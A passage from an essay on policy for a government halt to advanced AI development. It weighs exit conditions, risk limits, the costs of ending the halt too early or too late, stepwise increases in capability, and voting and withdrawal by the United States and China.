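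The plan also depends on early lessons staying useful for later models. If they don't, developers would need more productive research to keep both promises. Bostrom recommends waiting to do the research on stronger models, which might make it more productive, but a late pause can't undo a risk developers have already taken.

A monthly limit on risk would be a poor exit condition by itself. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% limit per company per month, which outside assessors would judge. A company that stayed at that limit for five years would have about a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assessors would also have to distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one without having seen the catastrophe, which is far harder than counting chips.

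### Ending too soon and never ending

Ending a halt too late means that some people die who might have been saved by stronger AI and others go without its benefits, but if governments end it too soon, everyone may die. Governments that have waited too long can also still end the halt the next year, while nobody could undo the release of a misaligned superintelligence. This favors continuing the halt when the evidence is unclear.

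The weakness of that argument is that the evidence may be unclear every year, so each extension would look reasonable and the halt could last forever, as Hanson fears. Deaths during the wait would also be irreversible. A rule that always favors waiting would be hard to defend to a patient whose disease only a stronger AI could cure, especially if researchers had made no progress for a decade.

Governments could reduce both dangers by raising the limit in small steps and studying each new level of AI before allowing the next. A mistaken step would then be less likely to be fatal, and patients could get some of the benefits before alignment was completely solved. The last steps would remain dangerous, since even a small increase might produce an AI that people couldn't control.

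They could also make it harder for one country to decide the outcome alone. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimous agreement seems unlikely. A halt could continue by default but require a public vote every few years, with the safety researchers' evidence published beforehand. But voting rules would not stop the United States or China from leaving and restarting development, so the halt would last only while both believed that waiting was better for them than going first.
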